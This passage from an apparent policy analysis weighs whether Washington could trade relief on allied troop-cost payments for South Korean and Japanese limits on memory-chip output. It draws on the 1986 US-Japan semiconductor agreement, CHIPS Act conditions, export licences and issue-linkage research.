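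Blessing led the Bundesbank, which could keep his promise by not asking the United States for gold. The Americans would have known at once if the bank had broken the promise, because they would have received the request. Sato's promise to limit textile exports depended on companies he did not control and a ministry he had not told about it. Checking the limits would have meant counting shipments of many kinds of cloth.

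This was probably the main reason Germany kept its promise and Japan did not, but the German promise was also easier to keep. It continued an existing policy, while the Japanese one required firms to give up sales they expected to make. If Washington had asked the Bundesbank for something that hurt German exporters, such as a large rise in the mark, Blessing might have had as much trouble as Sato.

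Chip production is closer to textiles in this respect, although Seoul would have to persuade only two large memory makers. Secrecy would work poorly because Samsung and SK Hynix would have to know the terms before their government accepted them. They would probably want compensation, as the Japanese textile firms did.

Toyoda and Gabe conclude more broadly that threats work better within one field than across two. Japan gave ground on trade because of trade pressure, not because of the link with Okinawa. The West German case is evidence against a general rule, since fear of losing troops helped produce a promise about gold. Threatening to withdraw troops gave Washington more useful leverage than Okinawa did, because it could withdraw one brigade at a time and then stop, but could hardly take back the islands once it had returned them.

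## Limits on chip production that Japanese and South Korean firms have already accepted

Chipmakers in both countries have already accepted limits that Washington wanted. In 1987, under an agreement with the United States, Japan's trade ministry told memory makers to cut production so that they would stop selling chips too cheaply. The cuts tightened the world's supply of memory for a time. In 2024 Samsung and SK Hynix took American subsidies on terms that restrict their growth in China for ten years but leave them free to expand almost everywhere else.

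### The dumping cases behind the 1986 agreement

Japanese firms raised their share of the world DRAM market from under 30 per cent in 1978 to 75 per cent in 1986, while the American share fell from 70 to 20 per cent. These figures come from *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin 1996), a detailed history of the dispute. Irwin worked for the White House's Council of Economic Advisers in 1986 and 1987, when economists there doubted the industry's case, and he is critical of the agreement.

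The chip market slumped in 1985, and American firms accused their Japanese rivals of dumping, or selling abroad at unfairly low prices, often below cost. In March 1986 the Commerce Department announced provisional duties averaging about 40 per cent on newer Japanese DRAMs. The American industry had also filed a Section 301 complaint that Japan kept foreign chips out. Tokyo could settle both disputes or face the duties and perhaps further sanctions. Negotiators reached a deal on 30 July 1986, just before the deadline.

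The text is in GATT's *Arrangement Concerning Trade in Semiconductor Products* (1986). GATT, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, was the forerunner of the World Trade Organization. With the side agreements that the Japanese firms signed, the main terms were:

- The United States suspended its dumping cases on DRAMs and on EPROMs, another type of memory chip.
- Each Japanese firm reported its costs to the Commerce Department, which set a minimum American price for that firm every quarter.
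- Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) would monitor costs and export prices for sales to the United States and, "as appropriate", to other countries.
- Both governments said they intended to avoid policies that caused "inordinate increases in semiconductor production capacity".

The last item resembles what Washington is demanding of South Korea in 2026, but it specified no number or penalty and had far less effect than the minimum prices.

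A secret letter recorded that the American industry expected foreign firms to hold just over 20 per cent of Japan's chip market within five years. The two governments later disagreed about whether this was a promise, much as they had over Sato's secret promise on textiles.

### How a price floor became a production cut

The agreement set no ceiling on output. MITI ended up asking for one because the minimum prices could not hold without it.

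Japanese firms sold fewer chips in the United States at the higher prices but kept producing them. They sold the surplus in Japan, where prices fell. Brokers then bought chips cheaply in Japan and resold them in South-East Asia, where American buyers had begun to shop. Some traders smuggled chips into the United States from Canada or Mexico. According to Irwin, a car boot held about 25,000 chips, so a price gap of $2 could make one trip worth more than $40,000.

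In October 1986 the American chip industry complained that Japanese firms were selling chips cheaply in other countries. MITI, Japan's trade ministry, asked the firms to stop, but this had little effect because they were making more chips than customers would buy at the minimum prices. In February 1987 MITI asked them to make fewer chips.

Irwin puts the production cut at 10 per cent. GATT's *Japan* (1988), a panel report on the dispute, quotes a Japanese government paper that puts it at 23 per cent below the level of late 1986 in the first quarter of 1987, and 32 per cent below that level in the second. The Japanese government issued the guidance and should know what it asked for, but it wrote the paper in April 1987 to convince the US government that it was complying, so it had reason to choose impressive figures. Both accounts also describe what MITI requested, and actual output may have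 fallen by less.

MITI had no legal power to order the cuts. It published quarterly forecasts of demand and urged firms to keep production close to them. It also ran the export licensing system meant to keep advanced technology from Communist countries. In January 1987 it lowered the value at which a chip shipment needed a licence from 1 million yen to 50,000 yen. Applications almost doubled, and some took months to process. Japan told the panel that these delays were purely administrative, but Irwin writes that they could "unexpectedly arise" for firms that ignored the guidance. One of the least cooperative firms was the Japanese arm of Texas Instruments, an American company.

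The European Community complained to GATT that the scheme raised prices for its chip users, and in 1988 the panel ruled that Japan was illegally restricting exports. Japan argued that its requests were not binding, but the panel found that they worked like binding rules because firms had strong reasons to comply and the government organised the whole system. In March 1989 Japan said it would check prices only after export and abolish the committee behind the forecasts, according to SUNS (1989), a trade news bulletin. A chip output limit that relied on export licences could meet a similar complaint today, though governments could try to invoke the national security exception in trade rules.

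### The tariffs of April 1987

At the end of January 1987 the US government gave Japan 60 days to show that it was enforcing the agreement. On 17 April President Ronald Reagan put 100 per cent tariffs on $300 million worth of Japanese computers, televisions and power tools. Officials chose goods made by the main chip producers, such as NEC and Toshiba. They attributed $135 million of the total to dumping in other countries and $165 million to the slow opening of Japan's market.

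American intelligence had helped check compliance. In March the Central Intelligence Agency lured salesmen from Oki Electric, a Japanese chipmaker, into selling DRAMs in Hong Kong below the minimum price. American officials then showed the invoices to Japanese negotiators.

The tariffs seem to have made the companies take MITI more seriously. Irwin mentions reports that some MITI officials were secretly pleased, because firms could now see what happened when they ignored the ministry. In June Washington lifted the tariffs on $51 million of goods, and in November it lifted the remaining tariffs over dumping, which covered $84 million of goods. The tariffs over market access stayed until 1991.

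But a recovery in demand also pushed prices up and made dumping less tempting. The cuts had "clashed head-on" with that recovery and caused a shortage, according to *Japanese rein in chip output*, a newspaper report from December 1987. Japanese firms were raising production again by then, so the deepest cuts probably lasted less than a year.

### Higher prices and who received them

DRAM prices normally fall quickly once a new chip is on the market. After the agreement they rose in several countries:

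| Chip and market | Earlier price | Later price | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256K DRAM, United States | about $2.20, end of 1986 | $3.50, end of 1988 | up 59% |
| DRAMs, Singapore | $1.80, before the agreement | $2.70, about late 1987 | up 50% |
| 64K DRAM, Hong Kong | $0.50–0.65, July 1986 | $0.70–0.90, July 1987 | up 30–40% |

Singapore and Hong Kong supplied their own figures while asking the GATT panel to rule against the agreement. Irwin, the source of the American price figures, attributes the rise to a boom in computer sales as well as to the production cuts.

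EPROMs also had minimum prices, but no such price jump. American firms had never stopped making EPROMs, so Japanese producers controlled much less of the supply. A price floor apparently did the most damage where one country's firms dominated the market. South Korean firms have a similar position in memory today. Samsung and SK Hynix sell most of the world's DRAM and had about 95 per cent of the HBM market in 2025, according to the Korea Economic Institute's *Memory Serves* (2025).

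A minimum price based on current costs can also reduce investment. A chipmaker's costs fall as it gains experience, so it may want to sell a new chip below cost at first and earn the money back later, which the floor prevented. Baldwin argues in *The US-Japan Semiconductor Agreement* that the floor forced firms to reduce capacity and turned the market into a cartel. The cartel may have outlasted the guidance, since American DRAM prices stayed well above the official minimum even after MITI became less active in 1989. Irwin sees this as evidence that Japanese firms had learned to restrict output together.

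The restrained firms profited greatly from the agreement. Japanese producers earned $1.2 billion in 1988 on one-megabit DRAMs alone, according to market analysts whom Irwin cites. They would have earned some of that from the computer boom without a price floor, but Baldwin (1994), in *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement*, concludes that the floor guaranteed unusually high profits to memory makers. Japanese firms accounted for about 90 per cent of the memory industry. The floor did not apply inside Japan, so Japanese computer makers could buy chips more cheaply than their foreign rivals.

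Irwin cites a rough estimate that American buyers lost $1.2 billion under the agreement, while American chipmakers gained $260 million and foreign ones $835 million. If that is right, foreign producers received about 70 per cent of what the buyers lost. Another rough calculation suggests that computer manufacturers lost one job for each job the agreement saved in American DRAM production.

Reason's *When the Chips Are Down*, a magazine article opposing the agreement, quotes the economist Kenneth Flamm's estimate that the agreement added more than $100 to the price of a $600 computer. That seems high, because chips of all kinds made up 15 per cent of the value of American computer output in 1986. At that share, a $600 computer contained $90 worth of chips, and their cost would have had to more than double. But chips may have made up a larger share of the value of cheap computers.

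In 1989 IBM, Hewlett-Packard and other computer companies organised against the minimum prices, and the two governments dropped the minimums when they renewed the agreement in 1991. The companies that buy AI chips are far bigger and would presumably organise faster.

### South Korean firms filled the gap

Very little DRAM production returned to the United States. Micron and Texas Instruments, the two American firms still selling DRAMs on the open market, gained a great deal, and Micron's sales grew sixfold between 1986 and 1988. But the American companies that had left the business stayed out. Several of them planned a joint DRAM producer called U.S. Memories, but the plan collapsed in January 1990 for lack of money and committed buyers. Some Japanese firms opened production lines in the United States to avoid the minimum prices.

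The agreement had a more lasting effect in South Korea, where higher world prices helped Samsung, Goldstar and Hyundai enter the market faster. By the time Irwin wrote, Samsung had overtaken Toshiba as the largest DRAM maker. Samsung had begun making DRAMs before the 1986 agreement, so the agreement sped up its rise but did not cause it. This history gives Seoul a good reason to refuse any limit that leaves out possible competitors, because Chinese memory makers could gain from being outside it, as South Korean firms did after 1986.

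South Korean chipmakers soon faced the same treatment as the Japanese. Micron accused them of dumping in 1992, and the Commerce Department announced a provisional duty of 87 per cent on Samsung's DRAMs. In January 1993 the South Korean industry and government offered Washington an agreement modelled on Japan's. The companies would monitor their American prices, and the government would help American firms sell more chips in South Korea. Micron preferred the duties, and Washington did not accept the offer. The final duties, announced two months later, were less than 1 per cent for Samsung and about 7 per cent for Hyundai.

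South Korean chipmakers have already offered to monitor prices as a form of restraint to escape a tariff, but they did not agree to produce less.

### The CHIPS Act's ceiling on growth in China

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 offered companies money to build chip plants in the United States. For ten years after the award, a company that accepts the money may not substantially expand chip production in China or in a few other countries that Washington considers hostile.

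Under the Commerce Department's rules of September 2023, a recipient may not add space or production lines that raise the capacity of an existing advanced plant by more than 5 per cent. For a plant making older types of chip, the limit is 10 per cent. Companies can still replace machines and make existing lines more efficient.

Washington made both South Korean awards final in December 2024. Samsung was to get up to $4.745 billion for its plants in Texas, and SK Hynix up to $458 million, plus up to $500 million in loans, for its plant in Indiana. Each grant covered roughly an eighth of the planned investment. The Commerce Department pays in stages as companies build. Recipients have to report planned expansions in China, and the department can take back the whole grant if they break the rules.

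It is hard to say how much of this money paid for the limit, because most of it was clearly an incentive to build in America. The companies probably gave up little by accepting the limit. American export controls had restricted the equipment they could send to China since October 2022, so Washington could already mostly prevent what they promised not to do. For a similar reason, West Germany gave up little with its gold promise.

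The ceiling also does not reduce total output, because Samsung and SK Hynix can expand in Texas, Indiana or South Korea instead of China. The planned plants in the Gwangju region alone would cost far more than both American projects.

### Yearly licences for the Korean plants in China

Export licences are a tighter limit than the subsidy conditions. SK Hynix makes DRAM at Wuxi and NAND at Dalian, and both plants depend on American equipment.

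In 2023 the Commerce Department gave SK Hynix permission to bring American equipment into its Chinese plants indefinitely. Washington revoked that permission at the end of 2025 and replaced it with annual licences, according to Nam (2026), in *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion*. The licences limit the quantity of equipment and exclude any meant to expand the plants or upgrade their technology. Samsung's NAND plant at Xi'an lost its open-ended permission at the same time. SK Hynix got its licence for 2026 and was still negotiating the one for 2027 in early November.

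In return for accepting this limit, the companies get permission to keep running plants they have already built, but no payment. They have to ask for that permission again every year. The limit is also easier to monitor than the 1986 agreement, which required officials to work out the production costs of every Japanese firm. Officials now mainly need to know which machines cross a border.

SK Hynix wants to equip its second Dalian plant and argues that this should be allowed because the equipment would go into an existing empty cleanroom. Nam reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official responsible for export controls, told a meeting in late October 2026 that the United States did not want more American equipment going to China for upgrades or expansion. Washington had not formally refused the request. Even with a licence, the project might have exceeded the CHIPS Act ceiling,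 because the 2023 rules count new production lines as expansion, as well as new buildings.

### The two New York plants

The delay at Dalian contributed to the collapse of a $45 billion plan for New York state by Solidigm, SK Hynix's subsidiary. Solidigm might eventually have invested $100 billion there, but it had made the project conditional on the equipment licences, Reuters reported in October.

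Solidigm's decision to drop the project became public on 4 December 2026. The licences had still not arrived, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory, sources say* (2026). A spokesperson for New York's governor blamed the Trump administration for failing to "clear a path" for the investment.

One of the sources said a weaker NAND market had also contributed. The research firm TrendForce reported that NAND prices fell across all product lines in November, and it expects supply to exceed demand in 2027. SK Hynix had put off an American stock exchange listing for Solidigm that could have raised money for the plants. Anthony Picente, who heads the government of the county where the plants would have stood, mentioned the missing licences and a federal tax credit that expires at the end of the year, according to China Money Network's *SK Hynix Drops $45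 Billion New York Chip Factory Plans* (2026).

The licences probably mattered most at first, because the company had made them a condition before prices fell. After that, waiting for Washington must have looked much less attractive.

The production has not yet moved elsewhere. Solidigm says it is considering sites around the world. SK Hynix's plant in Indiana cannot replace the New York plants because it will package HBM. Yangtze Memory Technologies, a Chinese NAND maker, is well placed to take some of the sales. The cancellation has little direct effect on AI processors, which use HBM, but AI data centres also store data on NAND.

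### Payments to companies, and no sign of troop costs

In all these cases Washington offered or threatened something that directly affected the chipmakers. Japanese firms escaped dumping duties and then earned more from each chip. The South Korean firms took grants, and they need licences to keep their Chinese plants supplied. The type of offer has changed since 2024, and a company now mostly gains by avoiding a penalty. The Korea Economic Institute points out that the Biden administration used subsidies to reduce the cost of building in America, while Trump's tariffs leave companies to bear it.

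There is no sign that troop costs played a part. The 1986 text does not mention troops or defence, and Japan's first SMA did not prevent the US tariffs on Japan in April 1987. The alliance may even have led Washington to demand less. According to a former White House economist whom Irwin quotes, around the start of 1985 Secretary of State George Shultz and Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger stopped a plan to demand import targets from Japan by reminding Reagan of wider American interests there. But by 1986 the State Department had stopped defending Japan over chips, after the American industry won Shultz over.

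South Korea's 2024 troop agreement and the two CHIPS grants came only weeks apart. The Biden administration was trying to finish them all before Trump took office, which is a simpler explanation for the timing than a hidden trade.

The two grants come to as much as $5.2 billion, slightly more than Seoul could save if Washington waived South Korea's entire troop payment from 2027 to 2030. The grants were for the companies, which gave up only some growth in China. Relief on troop costs would go to the South Korean treasury, so Samsung and SK Hynix would get nothing for producing less unless the government passed the savings on to them.

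## What relief would be worth, what a chip limit would cost, and whether the promise would hold

When Washington drops a demand for money, its ally saves only what it would otherwise have ended up paying. The yearly value of that relief is roughly:

(payment demanded − payment now) × chance that the demand would otherwise succeed × chance that Washington keeps its promise

Nobody can measure either chance, so the percentages used here are illustrations.

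### What relief is worth to Seoul and Tokyo

Trump has talked of South Korea paying $10 billion a year for US troops. It now pays about $1.15 billion, at the December 2026 rate of roughly 1,320 won to the dollar. His chance of getting the full amount is probably below 5 per cent, because Seoul has a binding agreement until 2030 and he failed to get $5 billion in 2019. A promise to drop the demand might have an even chance of lasting, since a president can revive it later.

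Japan has no agreement after March 2027, so the American demand for over 600 billion yen a year is more likely to succeed there, with perhaps a 20 per cent chance. Relief would also be more likely to last, because the two governments would write the lower payment into a new five-year agreement.

| Relief | Gap per year | Demand succeeds | Relief lasts | Value per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul: Washington drops the $10 billion figure | $8.85 billion | 5% | 50% | $220 million |
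| Tokyo: Washington drops the demand for 600 billion yen | 389 billion yen | 20% | 80% | 62 billion yen ($390 million) |
| Tokyo: Washington forgoes a rise to 300 billion yen | 89 billion yen | 90% | 80% | 64 billion yen ($400 million) |

The last row uses the settlement that Japanese officials think likely. Avoiding that small rise is worth about as much to Tokyo as avoiding the huge one in the row above, because the small rise is much more likely to happen.

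The formula assumes that the payment stays where it is if the demand fails, which is true of Seoul but not of Tokyo. If Japan has a 20 per cent chance of paying 600 billion yen and otherwise pays 300 billion, its expected payment is 360 billion. Allowing for the chance that the promise fails, a promise to hold the payment at 211 billion would be worth about 119 billion yen a year ($750 million), and a promise to accept Tokyo's figure of 300 billion would be worth 48 billion yen ($300 million).

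Two experts' accounts suggest that 5 per cent may be too low for Seoul and 20 per cent too high for Tokyo. Hirohito Ogi, a former Japanese defence official, argues in the Institute of Geoeconomics' *Beyond a Zero-Sum Approach to U.S.-Japan Defense Burden Sharing* that threats to withdraw troops have little influence on Japan, because Washington needs its bases there to deter China. He thinks such threats can work on South Korea. Cha, in *South Korea’s Response to U.S. Demands*, also describes a South Korean government that can hardly risk a quarrel with the United States while it faces North Korea.

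But Washington can also use tariffs on Japan, and Seoul has refused to renegotiate its payment despite everything Cha describes. If Seoul's chances were the same as Tokyo's in the second row, its relief would be worth $1.4 billion a year, which is more than it now pays for the troops but very little compared with its chip industry.

### Chip revenues in 2026

South Korea exported $62.98 billion of chips in November 2026, more than three and a half times as much as a year earlier, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's monthly exports hit $121.6 bil. in November on record chip sales* (2026). At that pace, it exports $220 million of chips in two and a half hours. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI demand drives South Korean exports to record* reported that chips made up 51.8 per cent of the country's exports that month.

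| | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung's operating profit on chips | July–September 2026 | 106.5 trillion won ($80 billion) |
| SK Hynix's operating profit | July–September 2026 | 83.3 trillion won ($63 billion) |
| Sales of Japanese chipmaking equipment | Fiscal 2026, forecast | 6.55 trillion yen ($41 billion) |
| South Korea's troop payment | 2026 | 1.52 trillion won ($1.15 billion) |
| Japan's troop payment | Yearly average | 211 billion yen ($1.3 billion) |

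The Samsung figure comes from *Samsung Electronics posts record Q3 profit, revenue on surging chip demand* (Xinhua, 2026). Samsung's memory revenue was 140.7 trillion won, more than five times as much as a year before (박, *삼성전자, 분기 영업익 100조 돌파…메모리 매출만 140.7조*, 2026). SK Hynix's operating profit was 80 per cent of its revenue (Nam, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*, 2026). Together the two companies earned the equivalent of South Korea's yearly troop payment every 18 hours.

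These figures come from a boom, and both companies lost heavily on chips in 2023. But even if their profits fell by 90%, they would still earn enough in about a week to cover a year's troop payment.

Japan's equipment makers are smaller, but their sales still far exceed what Japan pays for US troops. The forecast in the table is from the *Market Forecast Report* (2026) of the Semiconductor Equipment Association of Japan (SEAJ). Monthly sales were running at 513.6 billion yen in June, according to SEAJ's *Japanese Semiconductor Equipment Industry Posts June 2026 Billings of ¥513,610 million* (2026). At that rate, the industry sells as much in twelve days as Japan pays for US troops in a year. SEMI (2026), the global trade association, expects worldwide equipment sales of $165.9 billion in 2026, which would give Japanese firms about a quarter of the market.

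Japanese suppliers' worldwide sales of chip materials are harder to determine. Evertiq's *Global semiconductor materials market reached a record $73.2B in 2025* (2026) reports that customers in Japan bought $6.8 billion of the $73.2 billion sold worldwide that year. The $6.8 billion measures purchases in Japan, not Japanese suppliers' sales. A common estimate puts those suppliers' share of the world market at about half, which would be about $37 billion.

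### How a smaller output can earn more

A 10 per cent cut in chip output would not necessarily cost 10 per cent of revenue, because scarcer chips sell for higher prices. The effect on revenue depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1 per cent.

If the elasticity of demand is a constant e, the quantity customers buy is proportional to price^(−e), so the price is proportional to quantity^(−1/e). Revenue is price times quantity, so cutting output to a fraction q of its old level multiplies revenue by q^(1 − 1/e).

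For a cut of a tenth (q = 0.9), this gives:

| Elasticity | Price | Revenue multiplied by | Effect on South Korean chip exports at November's pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | up 23% | 1.11 | +$84 billion a year |
| 1 | up 11% | 1.00 | none |
| 2 | up 5% | 0.95 | −$39 billion a year |

The last column assumes that the limit covers every chip South Korea exports and that all producers are under the same limit. Under those assumptions, South Korea gains if e is below 1 and loses if it is above 1, and the gain or loss is far larger than any relief on troop costs.

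Some evidence suggests that e is low now. The contract price of a common type of DRAM rose from $45 in July 2026 to $51 in November. *韓 11월 수출 1216억달러 '역대 최대'…반도체가 절반 넘었다* (박, 2026) notes that South Korea can now earn more from the same volume of chips. SEAJ quotes an industry forecast that memory sales will grow by 249.5 per cent in 2026. Factories cannot expand that quickly, so most of the growth must come from prices. DRAM prices also rose in 1987 and 1988 after Japan cut production, though a computer boom contributed.

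None of this measures the elasticity, though, because demand for AI memory jumped over the same period. Higher demand can raise prices even if customers are quite sensitive to price.

SEAJ reports that expensive memory is raising the prices of phones and PCs and holding down sales, especially of cheaper models. Companies building AI data centres, however, have kept buying memory. If a limit covered all DRAM, these companies could outbid phone makers, and the memory going into AI chips would fall by much less than a tenth. A ceiling on HBM would avoid this problem but be easier to evade.

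The formula is also unreliable for deep cuts. At an elasticity of 0.5, it implies that halving output would quadruple prices and so double revenue. Long before prices rose that far, customers would cancel data centres or redesign their systems to use less memory. Yet a limit meant to slow AI seriously would probably have to cut output by much more than a tenth.

### Costs that the formula leaves out

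The calculation compares revenue before and after the limit, but chipmakers would compare their revenue under the limit with what they expect to earn without it. SK Hynix expects the memory shortage to last through 2030, and Samsung expects a larger shortfall in 2027 than in 2026. If output would otherwise have grown by 15 per cent a year, a freeze at today's level would leave it about a third lower after three years than it would have been. At an elasticity of 2, revenue would be 19 per cent lower.

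Long-term contracts could remove much of the gain from higher prices. SK Hynix has already committed more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity to 14 large cloud companies, Nam reports. Suppose half of a chipmaker's output is under fixed-price contracts, the elasticity is 0.5, and the limit cuts all deliveries by a tenth. Revenue would fall 10 per cent on the contracted half and rise 11 per cent on the other, so the total would barely change. The chipmaker would do better under contracts that let prices rise with the market, but customers could still sue over missing deliveries.

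Leaving factories idle is also expensive. SK Hynix is bringing a new factory, M15X, up to full capacity by the end of 2026, and most of its costs would continue even if it stood idle. At an elasticity of 2, with costs unchanged, a 10 per cent cut in output would reduce the company's operating profit by about 6 per cent. At current profits, that is 5.3 trillion won a quarter, three and a half times what South Korea pays for US troops in a year.

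Samsung and SK Hynix could earn less under a chip limit that did not bind their rivals. Suppose the two companies have 70 per cent of the market and cut their output by a tenth, while other producers increase theirs by 1 per cent for every 1 per cent rise in price. With a demand elasticity of 0.5, the price would rise by 9 per cent. The two companies would earn nearly 2 per cent less than before, and their rivals would earn 19 per cent more. Over several years the rivals could build new factories, which would increase the two companies' loss. If the limit bound the rivals as well, the price would rise by 23 per cent and the two companies would earn 11 per cent more than before.

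### Who would get the money and who would bear the limit

The finance ministries in Seoul and Tokyo would receive the relief, but they would also lose tax revenue as the chipmakers' profits fell. If South Korea collected a quarter of the two memory makers' profits, a 1 per cent fall in those profits from their current annual rate would cost it 1.9 trillion won a year, more than its entire troop payment.

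Seoul could pass its savings on to the companies, but the money would make little difference to them. SK Hynix plans to return about 100 trillion won to its shareholders for 2026, some 65 times the troop payment. If Washington waived the whole payment, Seoul could instead give about 15,000 people 100 million won ($76,000) each every year, enough for a decent scheme for builders and small suppliers who lost work.

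Japanese firms would be less likely than South Korean ones to gain from scarcity. Limits on memory output would raise memory prices, but chipmakers would need fewer wafers and less photoresist, so Japanese suppliers of these materials would sell less and could not charge more. A 10% fall in their estimated $37 billion of sales would cost them $3.7 billion a year, about nine times the relief in the last row of the first table.

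Equipment makers would probably lose a larger share of their sales, because chipmakers buy many of their machines to expand. SEAJ expects Japanese equipment sales to rise to 7.40 trillion yen in fiscal 2027 and 7.77 trillion in 2028. If a limit merely held sales at the 2026 level, the industry would lose about 2.1 trillion yen ($13 billion) in sales over the two years. The average annual loss would be roughly sixteen times the annual relief of 64 billion yen.

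If the limit applied to Japanese inputs instead of chips, Japanese firms would make the extra profit, and South Korean and Taiwanese firms would bear the cost. Photoresist, for example, is a small part of the cost of a chip and hard to replace, so chipmakers would pay much more for it if Japan restricted supply. Japan and South Korea therefore have reason to disagree about which product to limit.

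If chipmakers gain from a limit, their customers pay for it, and many of the largest customers are American cloud companies. Washington would be giving up troop payments for a limit that made its own technology companies poorer, and those companies would surely object.

### When linking two subjects helps

Robert Tollison and Thomas Willett argue in *An Economic Theory of Mutually Advantageous Issue Linkages in International Negotiations* (1979) that combining unrelated subjects in one negotiation helps when each agreement on its own would benefit one side too much. The winner can compensate the loser with a concession on another subject, which is less conspicuous than a cash payment, something voters often dislike.

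Relief on troop costs fits this theory well. An American president would have trouble asking Congress to send Seoul a billion dollars a year for making fewer chips. Letting Seoul keep a billion dollars a year that it now spends on American bases would have the same effect on both budgets, and he could present it as alliance management. But the Pentagon would still need money from Congress to replace the lost payment.

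James Sebenius (1983) shows in *Negotiation Arithmetic* that adding a subject to a negotiation can make a deal possible or destroy one. If a chip limit would cost South Korea $5 billion a year and relief is worth $220 million to it, adding relief would not produce a deal. Relief can secure a deal only when the two sides are already close to agreeing. Each new subject also brings in people who can block the whole agreement, as Seoul found when slow investment held up its submarine talks.

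Most of the theory rests on examples, but Paul Poast tested it statistically in *Does Issue Linkage Work?* (2012). He collected data on European alliance negotiations from 1860 to 1945, including failed talks, which earlier studies had mostly ignored. He compared similar negotiations with and without an offer of a trade concession, and found that the offers substantially raised the chance of an agreement. His *Can Issue Linkage Improve Treaty Credibility?* (2013) examined buffer states, which lie between two rival powers and whose allies are especially tempted to abandon them. Alliances with these states held up better when the treaties also contained trade provisions.

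Poast's findings support the general idea that economic and military promises can strengthen each other, but they support this particular trade less strongly. The governments he studied offered each other something new, whereas dropping the $10 billion figure would only remove a threat. Matching similar cases also cannot rule out that governments made trade offers mainly when they already expected to succeed.

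In *International Institutions and Issue Linkage* (2004), Christina Davis studied American negotiations with Japan and the European Community over farm trade between 1970 and 1999. Japan and the Community opened their markets more when a formal negotiating framework tied agriculture firmly to other subjects. She argues that Japanese and European manufacturers lobbied against their own countries' farmers because they wanted the rest of the package. In *Linkage Diplomacy* (2009), she examines the alliance between Britain and Japan from 1902 to 1923, and interprets the tariff concessions that Japan gave Britain in 1911 as a way to strengthen support for it.

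Davis's work on farm trade points to a serious weakness in trading troop costs for chips. Samsung and SK Hynix would have every reason to lobby against a limit, as the farmers did. Nobody in South Korea would lobby hard for a smaller troop payment, because taxpayers would save only about 30,000 won ($22) each even if Washington waived the whole sum. Carmakers might well support a package that guaranteed them lower tariffs, so Davis's findings favour including tariffs in the deal.

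### Paying for a dropped demand

The most important objection to the trade is that it would show Washington it can obtain a real concession by naming a large number. If Seoul accepts a chip limit because Washington drops the $10 billion figure, Washington can easily name another. Tokyo and every other ally that hosts American troops would also be watching. Recent events support this objection. Seoul promised $350 billion of investment in 2025, which Cha puts at 72 per cent of that year's government budget and over 18 per cent of GDP. A year later Washington was proposing new tariffs because of South Korea's factories.

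Refusing has not stopped the demands either. Seoul gave Trump nothing for dropping the $5 billion demand in 2020, and he was asking for more money five years later, so it is hard to say how many extra demands a concession would cause. Even a small increase would matter, because Seoul loses little by refusing a demand, but making a concession to end one could cost billions.

The objection does not apply to a cut in the existing payment. Washington would be giving up money it already receives, which it cannot create by making a threat. Seoul could therefore refuse on principle to limit chip output in return for Washington dropping any demand, but still accept a limit in return for a lower payment. The distinction is less clear for Tokyo, because its current agreement is ending and the two governments disagree about what the normal payment is.

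In *The Burden-Sharing Dilemma*, Brian Blankenship (2023) uses case studies of American pressure on allies in Cold War alliances to argue that a protector has to choose between saving money and keeping influence, because an ally that does more for its own defence can more easily ignore the protector's wishes. Pressure works best when the protector combines threats of abandonment with assurances that it will stay if the ally cooperates.

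One implication is that the assurance matters as much as the threat. If Seoul expects new demands whatever it does, it has little reason to give way. The other implication favours relief, because Washington's demands for money may use up influence it would need to get a chip limit, and dropping them could preserve some of it. Blankenship is mainly concerned with allies' own military effort, though, and paying an American base's electricity bill does not make South Korea more independent.

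### Clauses that could make relief last

The simplest protection would be a longer SMA, such as one running to 2035 for South Korea or for ten years instead of five in Japan. But a president could still abandon it, and Washington can ask for things other than the payment. Nor would a clause about troop costs have stopped American immigration officers from detaining 317 South Korean workers at a battery plant in Georgia in September 2025. Cha recounts that companies then suspended investments the White House had been trying to attract.

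The governments could also proceed in stages, so that neither had much to lose if the other stopped. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose building up gradually to a halt on dangerous AI development. This is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement. A trade with Seoul could follow the same pattern:

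- In the first year, Samsung and SK Hynix report their HBM output to inspectors, and Washington cuts the troop payment by a tenth.
- In the second year, the companies hold output at the reported level, and Washington cuts the payment by half.
- From the third year, a lower ceiling applies to every member's producers on the same day, and Washington waives the payment.

The early steps would be cheap and reversible, and they would produce the reliable output figures that any ceiling needs. But the cost to South Korea rises much faster than the relief, which cannot exceed its full payment toward US troop costs. By the third year, Washington would have to offer something else.

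An automatic release would go further by ending the limit if Washington reopened the payment terms. A president who wanted more money would have to weigh it against losing the limit, and Seoul would not have to accuse anyone of bad faith or wait for a court. The two sides would need a trigger that anyone could check, such as a written request for more than the agreed sum. That trigger would exclude many of Trump's remarks to reporters, which would have ended the limit several times since 2025 if they had counted.

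The speed of release from a limit also matters. If a limit cost South Korea $39 billion a year, as in the less favourable case above, a release that took three months would cost it almost $10 billion, more than eight times the annual troop payment. Companies could raise output quickly only if they had kept spare machines ready, which is expensive. If the limit had stopped them from building factories, they would need years to catch up.

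Automatic release has a deeper problem. Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to lead the agreement, but China would have little reason to accept a limit that could collapse over a dispute between Washington and Seoul about troop costs. An American president who disliked the limit could also end it deliberately by withdrawing the relief. It would be safer to keep the limit in place and penalize Washington instead. For example, the United States could owe South Korea the relief it had withdrawn plus a fixed sum. Seoul would then have to trust Washington to pay the penalty, so it might ask for several years of relief in advance.

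Seoul and Tokyo could strengthen any of these clauses by negotiating together. Cha notes that they dealt with Trump's tariffs separately, which gave Washington the advantage. If a new payment demand on either country triggered a penalty in both agreements, Washington would face twice the penalty. The two governments do not have a long record of bargaining jointly with the United States, though they had grown closer by 2025.

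### The case for including relief in a larger package

Relief cannot cover the cost of a chip limit, but it could still be useful in an agreement that dealt with the larger costs in other ways. If American, Chinese, South Korean and Japanese producers all accepted limits at the same time, and demand for memory stayed as strong as it is now, Samsung and SK Hynix might lose little or nothing in the early years. Washington could also promise to keep its general tariff on South Korean goods at 15 per cent, which exporters would value. Seoul's remaining objections would then be largely political, and relief is well suited to addressing those.

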